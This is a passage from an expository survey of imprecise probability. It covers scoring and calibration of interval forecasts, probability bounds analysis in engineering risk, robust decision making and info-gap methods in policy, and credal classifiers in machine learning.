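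Suppose a town can build a flood wall that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, and its engineers put the probability of a flood between 0.001 and 0.2. The expected saving is between 0.1 and 20, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the town to build the wall or not. Bradley would regard this permissiveness as correct rather than a defect in the theory. He argues in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that under severe uncertainty rationality may only rule out some options, and that looking for the best option with faulty probabilities does not guarantee success.

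The rules still exclude building the wall if it costs 25 and refusing it if it costs 0.05. The calculation also shows that the engineers need to find out whether the probability of a flood is above 0.01. More thought may not help them. Weirich notes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that a probability can remain imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives.

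If the town has to decide before then, its council must go beyond the evidence. So must a precise Bayesian who puts the probability of a flood at 0.02 and builds, since she cannot show that 0.02 fits the evidence better than 0.005. Her advantage is that she makes the arbitrary choice once, and her later decisions agree with it. The council could do the same by adopting 0.02 as a working figure for all its decisions about floods. Elga would object, as he does to the midpoint rule, that this makes the imprecision pointless. But under the midpoint rule the evidence fixes the exact odds, whereas the council knows that it chose the figure and could reasonably have chosen another.

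## Scoring and calibrating imprecise forecasts

If the council issues many flood forecasts, it can later compare them with what happened. Forecasters do this with a scoring rule, a formula that penalizes each forecast according to the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not.

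### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is q and she announces x. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she announces, and the squared term is zero only if x = q. She therefore minimises her expected penalty only by announcing her real credence, which makes the score strictly proper. The absolute difference, without squaring, lacks this property. Under that penalty, a forecaster with credence 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4x, which is smallest when she announces 1.

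De Finetti came to prefer scores to betting prices partly because a forecaster who is scored has no opponent to outwit. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain that a bookmaker with credence 0.5 in an event may post a price of 0.7 if he thinks his customer's credence is 0.75.

The Brier score also gives a reason for credences to obey the probability rules. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. Her total penalty is 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it does not. Credences of 0.45 and 0.55 would have lowered those penalties to 0.605 and 0.405. De Finetti proved that whenever credences break the rules, some other credences have a lower penalty whatever happens, and that this is never true of credences that follow the rules. Seidenfeld and his colleagues later showed that the same holds for every finite, continuous proper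 score. Someone who wants her credences to be close to the truth therefore has a reason to obey the probability rules even if she never bets. But like the betting argument, this one assumes that each credence is a single number.

### What to charge for "20% to 30%"

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, begin by asking what it means to say the probability of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 30%. To score that forecast with the Brier formula, someone has to pick a number from the range, and each obvious choice has a drawback.

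| Number used | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| the end nearer the outcome | 0.49 | 0.04 | "0% to 100%" never costs anything |
| the midpoint | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | the range costs the same as exactly 25% |
| the end farther from the outcome | 0.64 | 0.09 | exactly 25% is always cheaper |

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), a study of a medical expert system, converted imprecise assessments into precise ones before applying the Brier score. This is practical, but it does not score the imprecision itself.

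Another idea is to score a range by the end nearer the outcome and add a penalty for width. If the penalty equals the width, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 has a loss of 0.5625 whatever happens, while an exact 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. If the penalty is a quarter of the width, the range's loss falls to 0.1875, which is less than the 0.25 for an exact 0.5 and the 0.21 for a range from 0.4 to 0.6. People with either of those opinions would then do better to announce 0.25 to 0.75, so the size of the penalty determines what they announce, whatever they believe.

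### Why no single number works

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no adjustment of the fee can solve the problem. No continuous score that yields a single number is strictly proper for interval forecasts. We can see why by treating each forecast as a pair of penalties, one for each outcome. As an exact forecast rises from 0 to 1, the penalty if the event happens falls and the other penalty rises, so the pairs for exact forecasts form a continuous curve. The pair for an interval must lie somewhere in relation to this curve:

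- If it lies on the curve, the interval always costs the same as some exact forecast, so a person whose credence is that interval has no reason to prefer announcing it.
- If it lies above the curve, some exact forecast is cheaper whatever happens, and she should announce that instead.
- If it lies below the curve, the interval is cheaper than some exact forecast whatever happens, so a person with that exact credence should announce the interval.

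They did find a way to elicit each end of the interval separately from forecasters who follow Γ-maximin. The score for the lower end is the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 if the event does not happen. Under this score, the forecaster's worst case is always the lowest probability in her set, so her best announcement is that probability. A mirror-image score, with the penalty applied if the event does happen, elicits the upper end.

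Adding the two scores together again gives an imprecise forecaster a reason to announce a precise probability. Whatever happens, a person with a vacuous credence is penalized 2 if she honestly announces 0 to 1, but only 1.5 if she announces exactly 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank forecasts by the score for the lower end and use the score for the upper end only to break ties. This lexicographic score is strictly proper for people who follow Γ-maximin, either alone or to choose among E-admissible options. But because a better upper-end score cannot make up for a worse lower-end score, nobody can turn the pair into a payment or an average for comparing forecasters.

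### Can accuracy favour an imprecise credence?

The impossibility result is also a problem for philosophers who want to justify credences by their accuracy. Schoenfield argued that, under plausible conditions on how we measure accuracy, some precise credence is at least as accurate as any given imprecise one, however things turn out. She therefore denied that evidence can require imprecise credences, and she thought that even permitting them was hard to defend on grounds of accuracy.

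Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler generalised the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues and used it against Joyce, who wanted both to judge credences by accuracy and to allow imprecise ones. To keep both, Joyce was willing to give up the idea that inaccuracy is always a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead weaken the demand that a rational person expect her own credences to be more accurate than any others, requiring only that she expect no others to be more accurate. An interval that ties with an exact forecast would then be acceptable, although accuracy would give no reason to prefer it. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, interpret Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's work as showing, more broadly, that scores can inadvertently reward false precision.

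Benjamin Levinstein replied that the arguments fail if imprecise credences are indeterminate in Levi's sense. We can then measure the accuracy of each probability function in a person's set without assigning an accuracy to the set as a whole. He suggested that a person's credences may be indeterminate because she has not settled what she cares about in pursuing the truth. William James had observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims, and people can weigh them differently.

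### Two kinds of error

Jason Konek builds a similar distinction into the score. In *IP Scoring Rules* (Konek 2019), he complained that imprecise methods succeed in practice but lack a rigorous justification in terms of accuracy. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) scores the whole collection of gambles that a person is willing to accept. If a coin lands heads, she has made one kind of error for every gamble she accepted that loses on heads, and another for every gamble she did not accept that gains on heads. Her inaccuracy is the total of these errors, with larger losses and missed gains counting for more.

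Someone with a vacuous credence accepts only gambles that cannot lose, so she never accepts a losing gamble but misses many winning ones. Someone with an exact credence can make both errors. Which of them does better depends on how heavily each error counts. Konek proves that if a loss counts exactly as much as a missed gain of the same size, and the score treats all states alike, every probability function gives its own collection of gambles the highest expected accuracy, so imprecise credences have no advantage.

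The result changes if losses count for more than gains. Suppose they count double, and a person gives heads and tails equal weight. She minimises her expected inaccuracy by accepting a gamble only if the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss. She will then pay up to 1/3 for a ticket that returns 1 on heads, and the same for one that returns 1 on tails, because in each case she could gain 2/3 or lose 1/3. So her credence in heads runs from 1/3 to 2/3.

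So an accuracy score can favour an imprecise credence, but it does not yet connect that credence to the evidence. If losses count double, a person who knows that the coin is fair also ends up with the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. The width depends on how much she minds accepting bad gambles, so a fair coin would need a different weighting from an untested one. Konek wants to find, for every coherent state of belief, a score on which no rival beats it in all states of the world and every other unbeaten rival is also coherent. He describes his results as progress towards this. A theorem he credits to Van Camp restricts the most convenient weightings to ones that depend only on what a gamble pays in the actual state, and these weightings cover only a narrow class of imprecise credences.

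### Forecasts for someone who has to act

Fröhlich and Williamson think that earlier attempts left out the decision a forecast is for and the process that produces the outcomes. In their approach, a user chooses an action by Γ-maximin, and the forecast's score is the resulting loss. The outcomes come from a set of probabilities, like the tosses of a coin whose bias keeps changing, and the forecaster tries to minimize the worst average loss under that set.

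No fixed forecast scores better than the true set on this measure, though an exact forecast may score equally well for a particular user. Ranges become useful when the forecaster does not know who the user is. If the probability of rain varies between 20% and 60%, a user who loses only if it rains should plan for 60% and one who loses only if it stays dry should plan for 20%, so no single number suits both. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any forecast that differs from the true set, the true set does strictly better in some decision problem.

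Singh and colleagues also bring in the user, but they aim to make honesty the forecaster's best option. Suppose she believes the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.3. The user will pick a point in whatever interval she reports, such as a quarter of the way up, act on that probability, and give her a share of the payoff. If she knew which point he would pick, she could report only the probability at that point in her own interval. So the user tells her only that he will choose the point at random, with every point possible. If she evaluates each possible choice by the corresponding point in her own interval, reporting 0.2 to 0.3 is the only strategy that is best on average.

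The scheme is strictly proper only if three conditions hold. First, the user must have a unique best action for every probability, so a choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home is too coarse. Second, he must act on a single probability each time, which defenders of cautious decision rules may not want. The third condition is the strongest: the forecaster must adopt the user's rule to resolve her own indecision. If she is undecided between 0.2 and 0.3, it is unclear why she should accept his rule when she evaluates her own prospects. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the work as mainly theoretical and notes that it lacks a fully operational protocol.

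### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will, so that it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends the idea to intervals by requiring the number of events to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If she forecasts a 20% to 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on between 20 and 30 of them. Someone who always says "0% to 100%" passes this test without knowing anything, so calibration cannot be the only requirement.

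With exact forecasts, the true probabilities are calibrated and also have the best expected score. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that in the imprecise case, the forecast with the best score can fail to be calibrated. For example, suppose one forecaster serves two towns and sees only whether the morning is cloudy or clear. In the first town 90% of mornings are cloudy, and in the second 50%. In both towns, it rains on half of the cloudy days. On clear days, it never rains in the first town, but it rains 10% of the time in the second.

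If she wants the lowest average Brier score in whichever town does worse, she should forecast 50% on cloudy days and 0% on clear ones. This scores 0.225 in the first town, the lowest possible there, and 0.175 in the second. But in the second town it rains on a tenth of the days when she forecast no chance of rain. A forecast of "0% to 10%" for clear days would be true in both towns. A cautious user would then act as if the probability were 10%, which raises the score in the first town to 0.226.

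Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by comparing the forecaster to an insurer. She takes over the user's losses for a premium equal to the loss she expects from her own forecast, and she is calibrated if she breaks even in the long run in the worst case. For a 0% forecast she would charge nothing, but in the second town she would pay out an average of 0.1 on each clear day. For a forecast of "0% to 10%" she would charge 0.09, enough to cover her losses in either town. The choice between the forecasts depends on whether she cares more about the worst average score or about warning each user of the loss to expect.

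### What rounding does to real forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Many intelligence analysts still prefer words because they think world politics is too complex for exact numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this view with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Typical questions were whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date and whether a candidate would win Russia's 2012 presidential election.

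Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three equal categories, for example, a forecast of 97% becomes 83.3%. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely. Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. The official vocabulary of 2015 has seven categories of unequal width. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

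| Forecasters | Seven official categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "superforecasters", the top 2% each year | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding causes the largest proportional losses for the best forecasters because their original penalties are so small. If an event happens after a forecast of 97%, the penalty is 0.0009, but rounding the forecast to 75% raises it to 0.0625. Rounding to seven equal categories also worsened forecasts in the middle of the scale, so the losses were not limited to easy questions, though the average loss there was only 1% to 4% for the whole group. The exception was ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates, which rounding slightly improved at the median, probably because some of these forecasters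 were overconfident.

The study is strong evidence against coarsening numbers that people already have. If an analyst thinks the chance is 30%, replacing it with "moderate confidence" discards information. But the study rounded exact numbers to other exact numbers, and no forecaster reported a range. A forecaster who thought anything from 15% to 25% was reasonable could have entered 20%, so the results do not show that forecasters' credences were exact. They also provide little evidence about very fine distinctions. Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 categories on average, each around nine percentage points wide. The true number may be higher, because small differences are hard to detect without many forecasts, but the distinction between 0.75 and 0.7497 is far finer than the study supports.

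The results also cannot be carried over to questions without a track record. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the organisers wrote every question so that judges could settle it. People who had answered more questions, had an hour of training or worked in a team could make finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. This suggests that practice helps, though people who answered more questions also gave the researchers more data in which to detect small losses. Forecasters have had no such practice on questions like whether the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080, and their forecasts cannot be scored for decades.

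## Risk analysis when the distribution is unknown: bounds in engineering, robust plans in policy

Engineers often have to estimate the risk of a machine before it has a failure record to check the estimate against. They may know the range of a load but not its distribution, or how often each part fails but not whether the parts tend to fail together. Many fill such gaps with convenient assumptions, such as independence, and then run a simulation. Probability bounds analysis instead calculates the highest and lowest probabilities that fit what the engineers know. Policy analysts, who often know even less, tend to look for plans that would work acceptably in many futures.

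### Boxes around a distribution

A cumulative distribution function gives, for every value x, the probability that a quantity is at most x. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper function of this kind and includes every distribution between them.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) gives an example from animal health. An outbreak of a livestock disease would cost between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million, and the analyst knows nothing else about the cost. The probability of a cost above 15 million is then at most 0.5. If it were 0.6, for example, the mean would be at least 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 million, which is above the known mean. So at 15 million the lower cumulative distribution function is 0.5 and the upper one is 1, and similar reasoning gives the bounds at every other value. The gap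 between the functions reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and their slope reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the cost.

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes other ways to build a box. An analyst can assume the shape of a distribution and let its parameters range over intervals, or start from measurements with a known margin of error. Real problems mix these kinds of information. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026) works on a NASA benchmark in which part of a launch vehicle's behaviour depends on five inputs. One is an unknown constant between 0 and 1, another has a fully known distribution, and a third has a known type of distribution but a mean anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The remaining two may be correlated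 to any degree.

Because a p-box is a simple kind of credal set, it loses information. The box for the outbreak contains distributions with a mean as high as 15.5 million, although the analyst knows that the mean is 10 million. If she keeps only the box, she may overstate the expected cost by more than half.

### Parts that fail together

Suppose a system can develop two faults, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that at least one occurs and the probability that both occur depend on how the faults are related.

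| What the engineer knows | At least one fault | Both faults |
|---|---|---|
| the faults are independent | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| neither fault makes the other less likely | 0.2 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.1 |
| nothing about how they are related | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |

Both faults cannot be more probable than the rarer one, which gives the limit of 0.1. If the rarer fault occurs only together with the commoner one, the probability of at least one fault is 0.2. If they never occur together, it is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In general, for events with probabilities a and b:

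max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ p(both) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ p(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b)

These are the Fréchet bounds, and Boole's range for days that are both windy and wet is one example. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow the bounds without information about how the events are related.

Such information is often partly available. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, suggest that we can at least assume parts with the same manufacturer and repair history do not protect each other, which is the case in the table's middle row. They also warn that a single fire, flood or vibration can disable several parts at once, and that such common causes can often dominate random failures.

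A false assumption of independence is most harmful when a design relies on backups. If each of three pumps fails with a probability of 0.01, the chance that all three fail is one in a million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as one in a hundred, the upper Fréchet bound, if their dependence is unknown. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) cites the Fukushima nuclear disaster, where the backup generators stood in the same place and the planned redundancy failed in the flood.

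### Adding quantities

Similar bounds exist for sums. Suppose two repairs each take up to an hour, with every duration equally probable, and a technician wants the probability that they take at most half an hour in total. That probability is 0.125 if the durations are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.5 if he knows nothing about how they are related.

It is 0 if the second repair always takes 1 − x hours when the first takes x hours, because the total is then always exactly one hour. It is 0.5 if the second repair takes 0.5 − x hours when x is below 0.5, and 1.5 − x hours otherwise. Every duration of the second repair is still equally probable, but the total is half an hour in half of all cases and an hour and a half in the rest.

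More generally, let F and G be the cumulative functions of two quantities. For any x, the probability that their sum is at most z is no more than F(x) + G(z − x) and no less than F(x) + G(z − x) − 1. Choosing x to minimise the first expression and maximise the second gives the tightest bounds. For the repairs, F(x) + G(0.5 − x) is 0.5 for every x between 0 and 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.5, and the lower bound is 0. If the inputs are p-boxes, their upper functions give the upper bound and their lower functions give the lower bound. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) credits Williamson and Downs with explicit formulas for the different arithmetic operations. It also shows that a p-box for several quantities jointly is generally only an outer approximation, which contains every possible distribution and some impossible ones.

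### How software handles the bounds

Many models are too complicated for formulas, so Iskandar cuts the probability scale of each uncertain quantity into 20 slices of 0.05 each. Each slice corresponds to a range of values. For example, the lowest slice of the outbreak cost runs from 5 to about 10.3 million. A cell combines one slice from every quantity, and the computer finds the smallest and largest results the model can produce within each cell.

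The analyst's assumption about dependence affects only how much probability each cell gets. If the quantities are independent, she multiplies the probabilities of the slices. If she knows nothing about their dependence, she uses a linear programme to find the highest and lowest probabilities an outcome can have while every slice keeps its total of 0.05. The work grows quickly with the number of quantities. Four quantities with 20 slices each produce 160,000 cells, and twenty quantities with only five slices each produce about 95 trillion.

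Gray and colleagues built Puffin, a prototype that rewrites a program so that ordinary numbers become intervals or p-boxes, and every addition or multiplication becomes an operation on these. This avoids running the model on each cell, but it produces bounds that are too wide when a variable appears more than once in a calculation.

For example, let two independent faults have probabilities a, between 0.1 and 0.3, and b, between 0.2 and 0.4. The formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for the probability of at least one fault gives the correct range, 0.28 to 0.58. The formula a + b − ab is algebraically the same, but gives 0.18 to 0.68. To find the lower end, the software uses the smallest a in the sum and the largest a in the product, as if a could have two values at once. The bounds still contain the true answer, but in a long simulation that reuses its own results at every step, the excess width can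 accumulate until the bounds are too wide to be useful.

Programmers can rewrite a formula so that each variable appears only once, or cut an interval into small pieces, calculate with each, and combine the results. Rewriting does not always work. For example, the formula for the distance an accelerating object covers, ut + ½at², contains the time t twice. Gray and colleagues show a version that contains t once but repeats the speed u and the acceleration a.

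### Comparison with two-level simulation

Two-level Monte Carlo simulation is a more familiar way to separate ignorance from chance. An outer loop draws values for the quantities that are fixed but unknown, and for each draw an inner loop simulates the chance events. The resulting collection of distributions shows how much the answer depends on the unknown values. The method works with any model without changes to it, but the analyst has to choose a distribution for the outer draws.

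Gray and colleagues give an example of how much assumptions about distributions and dependence can affect a risk estimate. Five quantities each lie between 0 and 1, nothing else is known about them, and a harmful event occurs if their sum reaches 4.5. A simulation with a million draws from independent uniform distributions gives this event a probability of about 0.00025. If the quantities were still uniformly distributed but always equal to one another, the probability would be 0.1, about 400 times as high. Without the assumption of uniform distributions, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

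Suppose the five are constants that an analyst samples in an outer loop. With 1,000 draws there is a 77% chance that no total reaches 4.5, and she may well conclude that the bad outcome cannot happen. Interval arithmetic shows that the total could be as high as 5, but not whether this is a remote possibility. Using only the limits also discards any evidence she has that high values are rare.

Gray and colleagues think that underestimates of this kind contributed to several engineering failures. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 flights. The fleet lost 2 shuttles in its 135 flights.

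### Inspecting a herd

Iskandar applied the method to an illustrative model, adapted from Troffaes and Gosling, in which officials decide how many animals in an imported herd to test. Infected animals that pass may cause an outbreak with the costs described above. If a test detects an infected animal, the officials destroy the herd. The probability that an animal is infected lies between 0.0002 and 0.0032, with a median of 0.0016. The test detects about 85% of infected animals and clears about 90% of healthy ones, and both rates have precise distributions. The table gives some results for testing ten animals.

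| Assumption about dependence | Median expected loss, in millions | Probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| everything is independent | 0.308 to 2.912 | 0 to 0.477 |
| unknown between infection rate and outbreak cost | 0.308 to 3.024 | 0 to 0.502 |
| unknown between those two and the accuracy of the test | 0.308 to 3.080 | 0 to 0.525 |

A conventional simulation, with a single distribution for each quantity, gave a median of about 1.4 million whatever dependence was assumed between the quantities. An official who saw only that figure would not learn that the evidence also fits a median twice as high or less than a quarter as high.

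Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affects the results, but in this model it matters much less than ignorance about the separate quantities. The upper probability is 0.477 under independence, and dropping that assumption raises it by at most 0.05. Small differences between the rows should be interpreted cautiously. In one comparison, replacing a specified correlation between the test's two accuracy rates with complete ignorance lowered the upper median from 3.024 to 2.968 million, although a weaker assumption cannot narrow exact bounds. The officials must still choose a decision rule, for which Iskandar suggests interval dominance, maximality or Γ-maximin.

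### Invented probabilities

Bounds help when analysts can at least name the relevant quantities and limit their ranges. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King argue that for many questions in business and government, analysts cannot do this. They revive Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and object to models that need numbers nobody has, because users then invent them. One of their examples is the British guidance for appraising transport projects, which relies on forecasts of details such as the number of people per car decades from now.

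In August 2007, during the financial crisis, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed a normal distribution, nobody should expect one such move in the lifetime of the universe. The bank had calculated the probability within a model without allowing for the possibility that the model was wrong. Kay and King recommend that decision makers first ask what is going on, and then choose plans that can cope with many outcomes.

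A Bayesian can reply that this argument counts against relying on one distribution, not against using probability. Suppose the bank had given 1% credence to the hypothesis that typical moves had become ten times as large. Under that hypothesis, the loss of 25 standard deviations would have been one of 2.5, which happens on about 0.6% of days. The overall probability of the loss would then have been at least 0.00006 a day, or about once in 60 years of trading. The Bayesian can also say that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. If the town council builds its flood wall, it acts as if the probability of a flood were above 0.01, and its critics could examine that judgement more easily if the council stated it.

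The reply is convincing about the bank, where a small allowance for error would have changed the answer enormously, but less so about traffic in the distant future. Kay and King can object that the 1% is as much an invention as the numbers they criticise, and that no list of hypotheses covers what nobody has thought of. The council's behaviour also doesn't establish an exact probability, since building the wall shows only that the council treats the probability of a flood as higher than 0.01. It may have no view on whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.1.

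### Testing plans instead of predicting

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method for planning when the distribution is unknown. They ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Lempert explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that the method uses computers to reach better decisions, not to make better predictions.

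The participants first agree on their goals, the possible actions, the uncertain factors that matter, and a model that connects these. They do not have to agree on probabilities. Analysts then run every candidate plan through the model in thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. In a step called scenario discovery, an algorithm searches for a simple description of the futures in which a plan fails. The participants use this to revise the plan, often by adding actions to take only if warning signs appear, then test it again.

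A good description of failure should include most of the futures in which the plan fails and few of the others. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The algorithm identifies 180 futures that combine high demand with low rainfall, and the plan fails in 150 of them. This description includes 75% of the failures (its coverage), and 83% of the futures that fit it are failures (its density). Adding a third condition usually raises the density and lowers the coverage.

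One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River. The American government and the seven states that share the river commissioned a study of its future. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), by David Groves and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes their part in it. Treaties and agreements promise the states and Mexico 16.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), but the river carried only about 15 million a year on average during the twentieth century. According to Lempert (2016), the analysts tested strategies over 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures of water supply, energy, recreation, and economic and environmental performance.

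One possible failure was that the upstream states would let through less than the 75 million acre-feet of water that the downstream states are entitled to in any ten years. The search found that this happened mainly when the river's long-term average flow was below 13.8 million acre-feet a year and its average during some eight-year drought was below 11.2 million. Planners can agree to watch for these conditions even if they disagree about how the climate will change.

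The plans followed a pattern that Lempert summarises as act, monitor and respond. Measures that help in almost every future, such as saving water in cities and on farms, could start early. Expensive ones, such as desalination, could wait until river flows or reservoir levels showed that they were necessary. This avoids paying now for a disaster that may not come, but it works only if the signs appear early enough to build what is needed, so it suits a slow decline in a river's flow better than a sudden catastrophe.

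### Searching around a best guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also does without probabilities, but it starts from a best estimate. He places nested ranges around this estimate, each wider than the last. A plan's robustness is the size of the widest range within which it always achieves an acceptable result. The analyst decides what result is acceptable and prefers the most robust plan.

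Suppose a farmer's best estimate of future annual rainfall is 600 millimetres. Crop A gives an adequate harvest if rainfall is between 500 and 700 millimetres, and crop B does if rainfall is at least 520. The estimate can be wrong by 100 millimetres in either direction before A fails, but by only 80 before B does, so A is more robust.

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, objects that this tests a plan only near the estimate. If rainfall could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 1,000 millimetres, A succeeds over a range of 200 millimetres and B over a range of 480. The theory still ranks A higher because B's nearest failure is slightly closer to the estimate. Had the farmer estimated 650 instead, A's robustness would have been 50 and B's 130. Sniedovich argues that when uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be badly wrong, and then its neighbourhood is the wrong place to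 test a plan. He also argues that the theory is a version of the old rule of judging options by their worst case.

Ben-Haim's defenders answer that the worst-case rule needs a known worst case, whereas info-gap theory lets the range of error grow without limit. This distinguishes how people use the two methods, but it does not answer the objection about the neighbourhood. The theory is most useful when the estimate deserves some trust and only the size of its error is unknown, as with a measured load on a bridge. Trusting the estimate means judging that values near it are more plausible than distant ones.

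### Whether the scenarios contain hidden probabilities

Robust decision making avoids this dependence on one estimate by searching more widely, but analysts still have to choose which futures to include. The 24,000 futures in the Colorado study combined nearly 2,000 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs. About 1,750 of the flow sequences drew on tree rings, which preserve a record of droughts over many centuries, and 112 came from climate models. An analyst who judged a plan by the share of futures in which it failed would therefore give the climate models a weight of about 6%, although nobody had judged them 6% likely to be right.

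Spacing the futures evenly does not solve the problem, because futures that are evenly spaced in one quantity can be unevenly spaced in another. For a car journey of fixed length, for example, evenly spaced durations give unevenly spaced speeds. If analysts instead require a plan to work in every future, the spacing no longer matters, but one extreme future can rule out every affordable plan. They then have to exclude some futures as too far-fetched, which is a rough judgement of probability.

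Defenders can reply that the method uses the futures to find the conditions under which a plan fails, not to estimate how often it will fail. This is largely right. The two conditions on the Colorado's flow would mean the same thing if the analysts had run twice as many futures from climate models. But coverage and density are shares of the sampled futures, so the choice of sample can still affect which description the algorithm picks.

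Once planners know the conditions under which a plan fails, they can bring in probabilities explicitly. Suppose a desalination plant costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 20 if the river's flow fell below the critical level. The plant is worth building if the probability of such a fall is above 0.1. If hydrologists' estimates run from 0.2 to 0.5, the planners can build without settling the disagreement. If the estimates run from 0.05 to 0.4, they still have to settle whether the probability is above 0.1, but this is a narrower question than the original dispute about thousands of futures.

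## Credal models in machine learning

Planners who doubt a hydrologist's figure can ask her how she arrived at it, but a program that labels thousands of photographs a day needs an automatic way to show which of its probabilities are based on little evidence. Many such programs are classifiers, which give each possible class a probability, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox for a photograph.

A single probability distribution cannot show whether a classifier's uncertainty is epistemic, from a lack of examples, or aleatoric, from ambiguity in the input. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, illustrate the problem with a restaurant review: "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A classifier might put the probability that the reviewer liked the service at 60% because few of the reviews it learned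 from had phrases like "I suppose", in which case more examples would help. It might also give 60% because the sentence is ambiguous and careful readers would disagree about it, so more examples would not help. Similarly, an output of 50% cat and 50% dog might come from a blurred photograph of a familiar animal or from a picture of a tractor. A credal set can distinguish these two cases because it can be narrow for the blurred photograph and wide for the tractor.

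### Classifiers that may return several classes

Marco Zaffalon introduced the naive credal classifier around 2001. It extends the naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs with each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent within a class. Zaffalon replaced the single prior distribution with a set of priors, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. His classifier rules out a class only if some other class is more probable under every prior in the set. It returns all the remaining classes, so it may return more than one.

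Suppose the training data contain five birds with a certain marking, three finches and two sparrows. With s = 2, the probability that the next such bird is a finch ranges from 0.43 to 0.71, and the credal classifier returns "finch or sparrow". With 30 finches and 20 sparrows, the interval is 0.58 to 0.62, and it returns "finch". An ordinary classifier would estimate the probability at about 0.6 in both cases.

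Credal networks apply the same idea to many connected variables. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table with one row of probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. A credal network has a credal set in each row instead, and usually combines the sets under strong independence. To find the lowest probability of a disease given some symptoms, a program may have to search combinations of the sets' extreme points. If a hundred rows each contain an interval, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good algorithms avoid checking them all, but exact inference is NP-hard, as it is in Bayesian networks, so no known method is fast for every large network.

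### Credal sets from neural networks

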